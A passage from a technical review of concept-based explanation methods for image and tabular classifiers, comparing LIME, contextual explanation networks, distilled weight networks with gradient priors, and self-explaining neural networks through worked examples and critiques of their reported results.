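The freedom in the weights also has practical consequences. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations still fit when their features are bad. They used handwritten digits from MNIST and film reviews from IMDB, which a model has to classify as positive or negative. They trained ordinary networks on the full images and texts, then used LIME to explain the networks in terms of simpler features. These features were the pixels of a smaller image or a summary of edge directions for the digits, and the words present or a list of topics for the reviews.

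Contextual explanation networks, trained for comparison, compute the weights from the full image or text but have to apply them to the simpler features to make a prediction. With good features, these networks did about as well as the ordinary network on the digits (0.73% to 0.76% errors, against 0.75%) and better on the reviews.

In one experiment, Al-Shedivat and colleagues added random noise to the simpler features and left the full images and texts clean. The ordinary networks never used the simpler features, so their outputs stayed the same, and LIME's explanations continued to fit those outputs almost perfectly at every noise level. In their longer paper on contextual explanation networks, the researchers describe this as fitting the network "essentially using pure noise". The contextual explanation networks made more errors as the noise increased.

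Another experiment used only a random selection of the features. LIME again fitted the outputs despite the lost information, while the errors of the contextual explanation networks grew as more features were removed.

These results show that a good fit is no evidence that the listed features matter to the network. A likely reason for the difference is that LIME fits its weights and a constant to the noisy features of each input, whereas a contextual explanation network computes its weights from the clean input and can't adapt them to the noise.

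Al-Shedivat and colleagues attribute the fault to explaining predictions afterwards. They may be right, but their comparison with LIME changes two things at once. Contextual explanation networks predict through their explanations, and they also mix their weights from a small set shared by all inputs, while LIME fits each input separately. A weight network trained to imitate another network falls between these two methods, and the experiments didn't include one.

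A model that predicts through its explanation does not always get worse when the features are bad. Al-Shedivat and colleagues warn that the model may learn to ignore the features if the full input is enough to predict the answer.

### Restrictions that narrow the choice

Getting a single set of weights requires an assumption that the outputs alone don't provide. The photograph with scores of 2, 1 and 1 and an output of 4 can illustrate the main assumptions to choose from.

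**Gradient guidance** starts from the explained network's slopes. Suppose they are 3, 1 and 1. Multiplied by the scores, they add up to 8, twice the total needed. Halving them gives weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the only weights that match the output and keep the slopes' proportions. Chen and colleagues use approximate slopes as prior weights to guide early training, and they compare only the proportions of the weights, not their overall size.

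The assumption is that the slopes are in the right proportions even if their size isn't right. The rule from Hesse and colleagues supports this for homogeneous functions of any degree, at least if one accepts integrated gradients from zero as the standard. The assumption fails when a concept's score is already so high that raising it further doesn't change the output. If the output rises from 0 to 1 as the score goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, the slope at a score of 2 is zero, even though removing the concept would reduce the output to 0.

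**Smoothness** means that similar inputs get similar weights. Suppose a nearby photograph has scores of 2.1, 1 and 1 and an output of 4.1. If both photographs have nearly the same weights, only (1, 1, 1) fits among the four sets in the first table. Two more neighbours, with small changes in the second and third scores, would rule out every other possible set. Al-Shedivat and colleagues prove a version of this for LIME. If the weights of a contextual explanation network change gradually and LIME samples close enough to the input, it recovers the weights the network used with high probability.

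Their proof varies the features independently of the input that determines the weights, which isn't possible when the scores and the weights come from the same photograph. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead add a training penalty that pushes the weights towards the slopes. Assuming smoothness is reasonable for most small changes, but it blurs the explanation wherever the network switches abruptly from one way of deciding to another.

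**Sparsity** means choosing explanations that use few concepts. In the example, (2, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 4) each use one, so counting concepts can't distinguish them. Another common method minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which selects (2, 0, 0). But this choice depends on the units of the scores. If the first concept's score were 0.5 instead of 2, it would need a weight of 8, and the method would select one of the other two.

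A sparsity penalty also assumes that the explained network relies on few concepts. Chen and colleagues worry that a weight network may put weight on very few concepts when the explained network uses many, and the penalty would make this error more likely.

**Sign limits** forbid negative weights. Chen and colleagues enforce this in some applications by passing each raw value z through log(1 + e^z), which is always positive. In the example, this excludes (3, −1, −1) and keeps each contribution between 0 and 4, but it leaves infinitely many solutions. Forbidding negative weights assumes that a higher concept score never counts against the output. That is plausible when body parts explain the score for "bird", but not when facial attributes explain the score for "attractive", where a goatee had a negative weight.

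**A shared dictionary** requires each input's weights to be a mixture of a few weight vectors that are the same for all inputs. With the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), the sums for the photograph would be 5 and 3. Only an equal mixture gives 4, so the weights have to be 1, 1 and 1.

However, the vectors have to be learned from the data. If every photograph can have its own mixture of two vectors, its single equation determines only that mixture and provides little information about the vectors. The vectors become identifiable when many photographs with different scores share nearly the same mixture, as in an ordinary regression within each group. A dictionary therefore assumes that the network has only a few ways of weighing the concepts and that each applies to many inputs.

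## Training a weight network to explain an existing network

Chen and colleagues narrow the choice of weights with gradient guidance. Their method needs a finished network, a detector for every concept and a collection of images of the kind the network handles, but not the correct labels for those images. One weight network explains one output, and its training goes as follows:

1. Freeze the explained network, so that nothing in it changes.
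2. Run an image through it and record the output before the softmax.
3. Run the concept detectors on the same image and record the scores y_1 to y_n.
4. Let the weight network compute the weights alpha_1 to alpha_n for this image.
5. Multiply each weight by its score, add up the products and add b.
6. Adjust the weight network's parameters and b slightly, so that the squared gap between this sum and the recorded output shrinks.

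Steps 2 to 6 repeat over all the images many times. The squared gap is the *distillation loss*:

L = (output − b − alpha_1 · y_1 − … − alpha_n · y_n)²

The target is the network's output even when the network is wrong. If it gives a sheep a high score for "dog", the sum should be high too, and the contributions should show which parts led to the mistake. Training on correct labels would push the sum down for that sheep and hide the error.

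The weight network is a 152-layer ResNet, a standard image network with shortcuts around its layers. Its input is not the photograph but the explained network's last convolutional feature map, the grid of filter responses from which that network computes its output. The weight network is much deeper than the networks Chen and colleagues explain with it, the deepest of which, VGG-16, has 16 layers with parameters.

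### Biased interpretation

When the weight network is trained on the distillation loss alone, it usually assigns nearly all the credit to very few concepts. Chen and colleagues call this *biased interpretation*. Their plots of 512 filters show large contributions from a few filters and almost nothing from the others. Most of the filters that responded strongly to the image get no credit.

They attribute the problem to the weight network's many parameters and compare it to overfitting. The form of the loss may also contribute. If training could adjust the weights directly, each step would change alpha_i in proportion to the residual times y_i, and so change the contribution alpha_i y_i in proportion to the residual times y_i². With scores of 10 and 1, the first contribution would grow a hundred times as fast as the second, and would have almost all the credit by the time the residual reached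 zero. Real training adjusts the weight network's parameters instead, but some of this tendency probably remains.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues measure how widely the credit is spread. They turn the sizes of the contributions into shares that add up to 1 and compute the *entropy* of the shares, which is minus the sum of each share times its logarithm. It is 0 if one concept has all the credit and log n if n concepts have equal credit. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of concepts (assuming natural logarithms, which the paper doesn't specify):

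| Explained network | Concepts available | Effective number, distillation loss only | Effective number, with gradient guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 256 | 47 | 170 |
| VGG-M | 512 | 151 | 334 |
| VGG-S | 512 | 59 | 341 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 81 | 377 |
| Face attributes (average) | 39 | 23 | 25 |

Biased interpretation was severe with hundreds of filters but mild with 39 face attributes. Higher entropy isn't always better, since the explained network may depend on only a few concepts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this entropy has no direct link to the true explanation.

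### The prior loss and its schedule

The remedy is a second term in the loss, which compares the weights with rough *prior weights* w_1 to w_n computed from the explained network's gradients:

total loss = L + (β/√t) · P(alpha, w)

P is the prior loss, β is a constant and t is the epoch (the current pass through the training images, counted from 1). With β = 10, the multiplier β/√t is 10 at epoch 1, 2 at epoch 25 and 1 at epoch 100. Chen and colleagues reduce the multiplier over time because the prior weights rest on strong assumptions. They want the prior loss to guide training in the early epochs and the distillation loss to dominate later.

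P has two forms, and both compare only the proportions of the weights. Where every concept should count in favour of the output, they divide the weights by their sum, do the same with the prior weights, and compute the *cross-entropy* between the two lists of shares. Writing p_i for the prior shares and q_i for the weight network's shares, this is

P = −(p_1 · log q_1 + … + p_n · log q_n)

The photograph with scores of 2, 1 and 1 has an output of 4. Its prior weights are the slopes 3, 1 and 1, so the prior shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same shares and give P = 0.95. Weights with shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 can match the output just as well but give P = 1.85. With β = 10, the second set of weights adds 9.0 more to the loss than the first at epoch 1 and 0.9 more at epoch 100.

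Chen and colleagues don't say which list goes inside the logarithm, but it must be the weights that the weight network produces. If the prior weights went there instead, the loss would be lowest when all the weight sits on the concept with the largest prior weight, which is biased interpretation again.

The cross-entropy needs positive weights, so the weight network ends in the softplus function, log(1 + e^z). It turns raw values of −3, 0 and 3 into 0.05, 0.69 and 3.05. If a concept is known to count against the output, one can use −y_i as its score and keep the weight positive.

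Where weights may have either sign, Chen and colleagues scale both lists to length 1 (so that their squares add up to 1) and take the squared distance:

P = ‖alpha/‖alpha‖ − w/‖w‖‖²

This equals 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 0 if they point the same way, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite.

### Two ways to compute the prior weights

**When the concepts are filters of the explained network**, the concept score y_i is the sum of a filter's responses over all positions in the feature map. Suppose the map has Z positions and each response rises by d/Z. The concept score then rises by d, and the output rises by about d times the average slope over the positions. The prior weight is therefore

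w_i = (1/Z) · (sum over all positions of the output's slope with respect to the response there)

Z is the same for every filter, so it cancels when P compares proportions.

The derivation assumes that the filter's responses rise equally at every position, but a filter for heads responds mostly where the head is. Suppose a map has four positions with slopes of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the filter responds only at the first, with a strength of 3. Multiplying slope by response there gives 1.2, while multiplying the prior weight of 0.2 by the concept score of 3 gives 0.6.

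**When the concepts have their own detectors** that share a layer with the explained output, no slope of the output with respect to a concept score exists, because the scores aren't inputs to the output. Chen and colleagues therefore change the shared layer's values x and compare the effects. They move x a small step ε in the direction that raises y_i fastest, which is the gradient of y_i. To a first approximation, the concept score and the output then change by

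change in y_i = ε · ‖gradient of y_i‖²

change in output = ε · (gradient of output) · (gradient of y_i)

where the last product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The prior weight is the second change divided by the first, and ε cancels. If the gradient of y_i is (3, 4) and that of the output is (2, 1), the prior weight is (2 · 3 + 1 · 4)/(3² + 4²) = 10/25 = 0.4. Pushing the shared layer towards more of the concept raises the output by 0.4 for each unit of concept score.

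The push may raise other concepts too. If "beard" and "necktie" had identical gradients, each would get the full effect of moving both, and the credit would be split equally between them. The prior thus assigns credit to concepts that occur together, but the assignment comes from how the step is defined, not from evidence about which concept the network uses.

### Animals and faces

For the animal experiment, Chen and colleagues used Pascal-Part, a set of photographs with marked object parts. They trained each network to distinguish one of six animals (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse or sheep) from random images. They used four network designs from the 2010s. AlexNet has 256 filters in its last convolutional layer, and VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16 have 512 each. These filters were the concepts. Chen and colleagues used the cross-entropy form of P with β = 10 and set negative prior weights to zero,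 reasoning that every filter represents a part of the target animal.

In the face experiment, they explained four outputs of a VGG-16 network trained on CelebA. The shared layer was the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 values. They used the squared-distance form and β = 3,000.

Because β is so large, the prior loss hardly fades. The multiplier is still 300 at epoch 100, when the prior loss is about 9 for weights at an angle of 10 degrees to the prior. The entropies that Chen and colleagues report imply that the variance of each of the four outputs is below 1, so if the training used outputs on the same scale, the prior loss still dominated at that point. The face results come from very different amounts of guidance. The earlier version used β = 0.2 for the faces, which helps to explain why guidance barely changed the effective number of attributes there. When Chen and colleagues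 tested how the number of concepts affects the fit, they set β to only 0.1/n.

### How well the sums match the networks

The percentages below are classification accuracies on the true labels, with the animal results averaged over the six animals.

| Network or attribute | Explained network | Sum of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| VGG-M | 94.2 | 93.6 |
| VGG-S | 95.5 | 95.4 |
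| VGG-16 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| Attractive | 81.5 | 76.8 |
| Heavy makeup | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| Male | 98.7 | 97.8 |
| Young | 88.3 | 85.0 |

The sums lose at most 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on animals and 4.7 on faces. But similar accuracy doesn't mean that the sum and the network agree on each image. In Chen and colleagues' earlier version, the VGG-16 network for cows was right 91.1% of the time and the sum trained to imitate it without the prior loss was right 97.2% of the time, so the two must have disagreed on at least 6% of the images. Chen and colleagues suggest that distillation filters out odd features that the network learned from irregular examples. That would help a classifier, but an explanation should reproduce the network's mistakes. They also chose the sum's decision threshold to maximise its accuracy.

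A more direct measure compares the entropy of the residual with that of the output. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has entropy ½ · log(2πe · σ²), so the difference between two entropies is the logarithm of the ratio of the standard deviations. The last two columns use this result, again with natural logarithms.

| Network or attribute | Entropy of the output | Entropy of the residual, no prior | Entropy of the residual, with prior | Residual spread as a share of output spread, no prior | The same, with prior |
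|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.45 | −1.62 | −2.33 | 13% | 6% |
| VGG-M | 1.45 | 0.15 | −0.76 | 27% | 11% |
| VGG-S | 0.78 | −0.88 | −1.20 | 19% | 14% |
| VGG-16 | −1.54 | −3.94 | −4.17 | 9% | 7% |
| Attractive | 0.11 | −0.51 | −0.33 | 54% | 64% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 27% | 47% |
| Male | 1.33 | −0.37 | −0.30 | 18% | 20% |
| Young | 0.28 | −0.35 | −0.38 | 53% | 52% |

The prior loss improved the fit for all four animal designs and very slightly for "young". It made the fit worse for "attractive", "heavy makeup" and "male". Chen and colleagues write that their method fits the output a bit worse than the baseline, but this is true in only three of the eight cases. The extra term can help because it gives the weight network n targets per image instead of one, which probably makes it generalise better. The gain for VGG-16 is less certain, because the average size of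 its residual, reported in the earlier version, rose with the prior loss and nearly doubled for cats.

The face explanations fit much less well than their accuracy suggests. With the prior loss, the standard deviation of the residual for "attractive" is 64% of the output's, which means the residual has about 41% of the output's variance. A bar chart of reasons for that score therefore leaves out much of what makes the score differ between faces.

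### Whether the contributions are right

Chen and colleagues also compare the contributions with estimates of the true contributions. One comparison again uses entropies, and a lower entropy of the error means that the contributions are closer to these estimates.

| Network or attribute | "True" contributions | Error, no prior | Error, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −1.18 | −1.35 | −2.39 |
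| VGG-M | −1.71 | −1.79 | −2.34 |
| VGG-S | −1.51 | −1.43 | −2.25 |
| VGG-16 | −3.74 | −1.96 | −4.79 |
| Attractive | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| Heavy makeup | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Male | 0.83 | 1.76 | −0.40 |
| Young | 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.77 |

The method performs best in every row. Without the prior loss, the error varies more than the "true" contributions do in five of the eight rows, so a constant guess would have been closer to the assumed truth than those explanations were.

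But the assumed truth comes from the prior weights. Chen and colleagues rescale the prior weights to the length of the weight network's output and multiply them by the concept scores. The error for concept i is then

y_i · ‖alpha‖ · (w_i/‖w‖ − alpha_i/‖alpha‖)

The squared-distance form of P is the sum of the squares of these brackets. Training on P therefore reduces the same error later used to judge the method, so the table mostly confirms that the prior loss had its intended effect. In the earlier version, Chen and colleagues themselves call it "quite problematic" to treat a feature's gradient as its importance in a single image.

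### Removing the parts

A more independent test works on the explained network. For each body part, Chen and colleagues set the responses of all filters with that part's name to zero and record how far the output falls. They scale the falls so that they add up to the output and treat the results as the true contributions. An invented dog with an output of 10 shows the calculation, with b at 0:

| Part | Output without it | Fall | "True" contribution | Contribution in the explanation | Error |
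|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Torso | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Legs | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The falls add up to 8, so each is multiplied by 10/8. The reported error for each part is its average error divided by the average size of the output, both taken over a set of images. If all the images were like this one, the errors would be 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. When b isn't zero, even a perfect explanation has some error, because its contributions add up to the output minus b, while the "true" ones add up to the whole output.

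Chen and colleagues report the test only for dogs:

| | Eye | Mouth and nose | Ear | Torso | Leg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0.399 | 0.267 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.084 | 0.164 |
| β = 10 | 0.202 | 0.140 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| β = 25 | 0.181 | 0.153 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.053 | 0.089 |

This is the best evidence that gradient guidance improves the explanations. Most of the gain comes from the eyes and from the mouth and nose. With β = 10, the errors for torso and leg are slightly larger than without the prior loss. The earlier version lists the last row's figures under β = 10, so it isn't certain which setting produced them.

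The remaining errors are large compared with the precision of the published explanations. An average error of 0.1 is 10% of the typical output, whereas the explanation of the bird photograph attributes 7.1% to the wing and 2.5% to the legs and feet. If the errors for birds are similar to those for dogs, such small shares may be mostly noise.

Removal has its own weaknesses. If a network adds 6 to the output when it detects eyes or a mouth, and 2 when it detects a torso, the output for a dog with all three is 8. Removing only the eyes or only the mouth changes nothing, so after scaling, the torso gets all 8 points even though the eyes and mouth account for 6. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) raise two more general objections in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. Setting something to zero may fail to delete the concept or may disturb others, and the altered values may be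 so unlike those in training that the network's response to them means little. They consider removal tests too unreliable to use. That seems too strict for comparing two explanations of the same network, since both are measured against the same flawed standard, but it is a good reason not to read 0.089 as the distance from the truth.

The removal test isn't fully independent of gradients either. If the layers above the filters are nearly linear, the drop in the network's output after removing a part is close to the gradients times the filter responses, so the test will favour gradient-based methods.

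### A cheaper competitor

The experiments don't show how much the weight network adds to the gradients. In the example with slopes of 3, 1 and 1, the halved slopes match the output exactly and have the lowest possible prior loss, so they are the best solution at every epoch, however small the multiplier has become. The same holds for any image where scaling the prior weights by some positive number makes the sum match the output. Letting the prior loss fade matters only because a single weight network can't reach this solution on every image.

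Once b is fixed, one can compute these rescaled gradients for each image with a single division, without training a weight network. They would have no residual and would score perfectly on the entropy measure of correctness. Chen and colleagues compare their method only with training on the distillation loss alone, so it's unclear whether the weight network beats rescaled gradients on the removal test. It might, because gradients can vary erratically between similar images and a trained network would smooth them. Evaluations of weight networks trained in this way should include rescaled gradients.

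### Other explainers trained by distillation

Gradients aren't always available. Banks and online shops often detect fraud with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a decision tree's output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. *ConceptDistil* (Bento, Moreira and colleagues, 2022) explains such models from their scores alone. One part of its explainer predicts the probabilities of six concepts, such as "suspicious email" and "good customer history", from a transaction, and a second part computes a weight for each concept from the same transaction. The weighted sum of the probabilities approximates the fraud score.

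The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1, which makes the sum a weighted average of the concept probabilities. If these probabilities lie between 0.2 and 0.9, no choice of weights can match a fraud score of 0.95. A good customer history was half as common in fraudulent transactions (14%) as in legitimate ones (28%), but its contribution to the fraud score can never be negative. It can lower the score only by taking weight away from concepts with higher probabilities.

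Bento and colleagues train a model to predict concepts and imitate the existing network at the same time, and the imitation can distort the concepts. They measure how well the model imitates the network as 1 minus the average gap between their scores. They measure concept quality by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a transaction with a concept gets a higher probability for it than a transaction without it.

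| | Match, LightGBM | Concept quality | Match, neural network | Concept quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no concepts | 93.3% | – | 98.4% | – |
| Trained together | 91.4% | 76.4% | 97.1% | 77.2% |
| Concepts first, then weights | 88.1% | 78.1% | 94.7% | 78.1% |

Training the concept detectors together with the weight network improves the match with the existing network by about 2 to 3 points but lowers concept quality by 1 to 2 points. Chen and colleagues avoid this trade-off by training the detectors beforehand. Bento and colleagues don't test whether the weights are right.

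*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, adds a causal graph, so concepts can influence one another as well as the score. The score's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the concepts' log-odds, with weights computed for each input. The contributions shown to the user are different numbers. For each concept, the explainer sets the concept to "present" and then to "absent", and adds the sizes of the two resulting changes in the predicted score. These contributions are never negative and needn't add up to any particular total.

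The match is 98.8% for a network that recognises warblers, a family of small birds, and 99.3% for a fraud network. An unrestricted imitation reached only 96.3% and 97.9%. The match is this high because, as Moreira and colleagues note, the part computing the weights also receives the explained model's score. This makes the match nearly worthless as evidence. If the score is 0.9, its log-odds are 2.2, and a weight of 2.2 on any single concept with log-odds of 1 reproduces it. With fixed weights, which don't depend on the score, the match was 94.3% and 96.6%.

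*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) uses distillation for the concepts instead of the output. It trains a branch attached to an image classifier to reproduce CLIP's numerical summary of each image. Comparing the branch's output with CLIP's summary of a phrase such as "blue feather" gives a concept score without labels. To find a concept's contribution, the method replaces the feature-map channels that matter most to the concept, one by one, with an average value and measures how far the class probability falls.

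In one case, a classifier mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. "Yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and masking the yellow regions corrected the answer. This is a useful check on that image, but Kuroki and Yamasaki judge contributions only by such examples, because there are no true values to compare them with. The contributions don't add up to the prediction, and two concepts that depend on the same channels can both get credit for them. Because the probabilities come after the softmax, a contribution can also change when only another class's score changes.

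### Successors since 2025

The closest successor, *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025), is for tabular data. It trains a network that computes a separate matrix for each input. The matrix turns the input's features into a few new variables, and a linear model with fixed weights maps these to the explained model's log-odds. Because both steps are linear for a given input, they combine into one weight per original feature.

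Suppose a customer has features x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1, the customer's matrix defines the new variables as z_1 = x_1 + 2 · x_2 and z_2 = x_1 − x_2, and the fixed weights are 0.5 and 0.3. The new variables are then 4 and 1, so the predicted log-odds are 0.5 · 4 + 0.3 · 1 = 2.3. The weights on the original features are 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and 2 · 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, which give the same prediction, 0.8 · 2 + 0.7 · 1 = 2.3. Piaggesi and colleagues train the matrices to keep inputs close together if they have similar features and similar predictions, so similarity between inputs partly serves the purpose that gradients serve in the method of Chen and colleagues.

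The method also accepts concept scores as features. The weights would then depend only on the concept scores, so the weight network couldn't use other information in the image to make up for a missing concept. However, many sets of weights would still fit the existing network's predictions.

| | What training has to match | What the user sees for each concept | Do these add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
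| Chen and colleagues | Output before the softmax | Weight times concept score | Yes, to the output minus b and the residual |
| Bento and colleagues | Probability, concept labels | Positive weight times concept probability | Yes, to the imitated probability |
| Moreira and colleagues | Probability, concept labels | Effect of switching the concept on and off | No |
| Kuroki and Yamasaki | CLIP's summary of the image | Fall in class probability after masking | No |
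| Piaggesi and colleagues | The explained model's predictions | Weight times feature (with a linear model) | Yes, to the imitated log-odds |

Other recent methods also use distillation, but without a weight network. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) fits a linear concept model with fixed weights to a network's outputs for the classes that the network tends to confuse. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a new linear model for every input, guided by a more flexible model, and predicts with the linear model. Its error was 5.59, compared with 5.25 for the flexible model and 10.81 for a single linear model fitted to all inputs. However, it uses ordinary features rather than concepts.

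Two methods for images edit the photograph instead of using distillation. *OCCAM* (2026) removes one concept at a time and records how the classifier's scores change. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, use a vision-language model to find images with a given concept, locate it, mask it and measure the change in output. Both methods can explain a model that can only be queried. They avoid the ambiguity of fitted weights because each number is a measured change, but they have the problems of removal, and the effects they measure generally don't add up to the output. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, get an exact sum by building input-dependent weights into the classifier.

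## Building input-dependent weights into the network itself

A network can also use the weighted sum as its prediction, and training then adjusts the scores and weights until the sum gives the right label. This removes the residual but requires training a new predictor, which may be less accurate than an unrestricted one.

### The argument over which to choose

Chen and colleagues explain networks that are already trained, mainly because this leaves their accuracy unchanged. A simpler reason to explain an existing network is that a bank justifying a loan refusal from last year has to explain the network it used then. Explanations from a self-explaining model trained since then would apply only to that model's own decisions, even if it would have refused the same loan.

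The usual reply is that a model that imitates the network is also a different model. LIME's explanations using noisy features showed that an imitation can match the network's outputs almost perfectly while its explanations are meaningless. For future decisions, the bank could switch to a model whose contributions do add up to the decision.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make two further arguments for building the weighted sum into the network. One is that explanations computed separately for each input can contradict each other for nearly identical inputs. When they added faint noise to an image of a digit, the network's predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the explanations from LIME and other after-the-fact methods changed considerably. This counts against LIME more than against a network trained to output the weights, because such a network is a single function of the input.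 One can also add a smoothness penalty to it whether or not it makes the predictions.

They also argue that in a model that predicts through the sum, setting a concept's weight to zero removes exactly that concept's contribution. In an ordinary image network, one has to cover part of the picture, and the covering itself may change the prediction. A built-in sum is therefore easier to test, but the test covers only the final addition, not how the model computed the scores and weights.

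Chen and colleagues also expect interpretability to reduce accuracy, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola hope to show that this conflict is a "false dichotomy". Later results support neither side completely, since the loss in accuracy has ranged from zero to 23 percentage points depending on the model and the dataset.

### Self-explaining networks

The *self-explaining neural network* of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola has three parts. A concept encoder turns the input into concept scores, a weight network turns the same input into weights, and the third part combines the products of the scores and weights. Each concept has a separate weight for each class, so with five concepts and ten digits, the weight network computes 50 weights per image. The explanation shows the five weights for the predicted digit.

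The last part is usually plain addition, but the definition is more general. It allows any function of the contributions alpha_i(x) · y_i, under five conditions:

- Each contribution has its own separate effect on the output, which doesn't depend on the other contributions.
- Raising a contribution never lowers the output.
- Between neighbouring inputs, the weights change little compared with the concept scores.
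- People can interpret the concepts.
- There are only a few concepts.

The third condition has a precise form. For every input x_0, there must be a distance δ and a number L such that all inputs x closer to x_0 than δ satisfy

‖alpha(x) − alpha(x_0)‖ ≤ L · ‖y(x) − y(x_0)‖

If L is 2 and a small change to a photograph moves the scores by 0.05, the weights can move by at most 0.1. L can differ from one x_0 to another, so photographs of a standing bird and a flying bird may still have very different weights.

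Under this condition, if a small change to the photograph leaves all the concept scores the same, the right-hand side is zero, so the weights must stay the same too. Near any given input, the weights can therefore depend on the image only through the concept scores. Contextual explanation networks, which use a satellite image to weigh survey answers, don't meet this condition, because their weights change with the image even when the answers stay the same.

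Training doesn't enforce the condition directly. It minimises a loss with three parts:

total loss = L_y + λ · L_θ + ξ · L_h

L_y is the ordinary classification loss, computed from the true labels. L_θ is the smoothness penalty, which stands in for the third condition. L_h is the concept-learning loss, mainly the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The constants λ and ξ set the weights of L_θ and L_h, respectively.

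Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately give the weight network most of the model's capacity. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their concept encoder has two convolutional layers with 10 and 20 filters, while the weight network has five with 64 to 512 filters. Most of the computation therefore happens in the weight network, which the explanation doesn't describe, so the penalty on the weights matters more.

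### What the smoothness penalty measures

The penalty compares the model with one whose weights are constants. Write ∇y_i for the list of rates at which the i-th concept score changes with each pixel. If the weights were constants, the gradient of the output f with respect to the pixels would be

alpha_1 · ∇y_1 + … + alpha_n · ∇y_n

The penalty is the length of the difference between the actual gradient and this one:

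L_θ = ‖∇f − (alpha_1 · ∇y_1 + … + alpha_n · ∇y_n)‖

Because f is a sum of products, the product rule gives the actual gradient as

∇f = (alpha_1 · ∇y_1 + … + alpha_n · ∇y_n) + (y_1 · ∇alpha_1 + … + y_n · ∇alpha_n)

The first bracket cancels, which leaves

L_θ = ‖y_1 · ∇alpha_1 + … + y_n · ∇alpha_n‖

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write θ for the weights, h for the scores and J for a table of rates of change. The gradient of θ·h is then θ·J_h + h·J_θ, and the penalty is the size of h·J_θ.

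The penalty therefore measures how much the output changes because the weights change, rather than how much the weights themselves change. If a slight change to the background leaves every concept score the same, any change in the output comes from the weights, and the penalty counts all of it. A model with a low penalty therefore can't easily let the background decide the class through the weights alone.

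Changes in the weights that cancel out are another matter. For any function c(x), one can add c(x) · y_2 to the first weight and subtract c(x) · y_1 from the second without changing the sum. This changes the vector inside the penalty by

c(x) · (y_1 · ∇y_2 − y_2 · ∇y_1)

The terms with the gradient of c(x) drop out, so the penalty doesn't depend on how abruptly c(x) changes from one photograph to the next. The bracket is zero wherever small changes to the image don't change the ratio of the two scores. The penalty therefore doesn't help divide credit between two concepts whose scores rise and fall in proportion. It helps when the scores vary separately, because a large c(x) then makes the vector longer unless other terms offset it.

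A penalty of zero doesn't guarantee that the weights change slowly. For example, if the output is the square root of y_1² + y_2², its slopes with respect to the scores can serve as the weights, which makes the penalty zero. Scores of 3 and 4 then get weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and swapping the scores swaps the weights. Scores of 0.03 and 0.04 get the same weights, so swapping them changes the weights just as much, even though the change in the scores is a hundred times smaller.

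When the scores can vary independently, a penalty of zero means that each weight equals the slope of the output with respect to its score. The output must then double when all the scores double, which rules out even a product of two scores. A strong penalty limits what the model can compute, so it will probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Accuracy and stability

The penalty reduced accuracy only a little on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Without it, the self-explaining network classified 99.11% of the 10,000 test images correctly, slightly better than a typical network of similar design. At the strongest setting, λ = 1, accuracy fell to 98.7%, and the number of errors rose from 89 to 130.

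Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, to predict risk scores produced by a company's secret algorithm. Their network was 82.02% accurate, compared with 78.54% for logistic regression, which uses fixed weights. The network computes its own predictions with the weighted sum, but because its labels come from another algorithm, it is in effect also imitating that algorithm. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 78.56%, about the same as other networks of its size.

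On COMPAS and a breast-cancer dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a trade-off between stable weights and accuracy. But adding some penalty often made the predictions more accurate, probably because it reduced overfitting. With the penalty, the explanations were also more consistent for two people in COMPAS whose records differ only in whether they are African American.

The penalty requires a lot of computation for larger images because it uses the rate of change of every concept score with respect to every pixel value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 21 concepts require about 3.2 million rates. Sawada and Nakamura write that the original design can't handle datasets larger than MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they could not run it on their driving images.

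Their modified version measures the changes relative to the features in a middle layer instead of the pixels. It also replaces the reconstruction with a small network that predicts whether a set of concept scores and a set of features come from the same image. On the driving images, the modified version reached an average F1 of 0.539, against 0.367 for a model without concepts. The new penalty takes less compute but gives a weaker assurance, because the weights can still change a lot if a small change in the pixels causes a large change in the features.

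### Weights computed from concept embeddings

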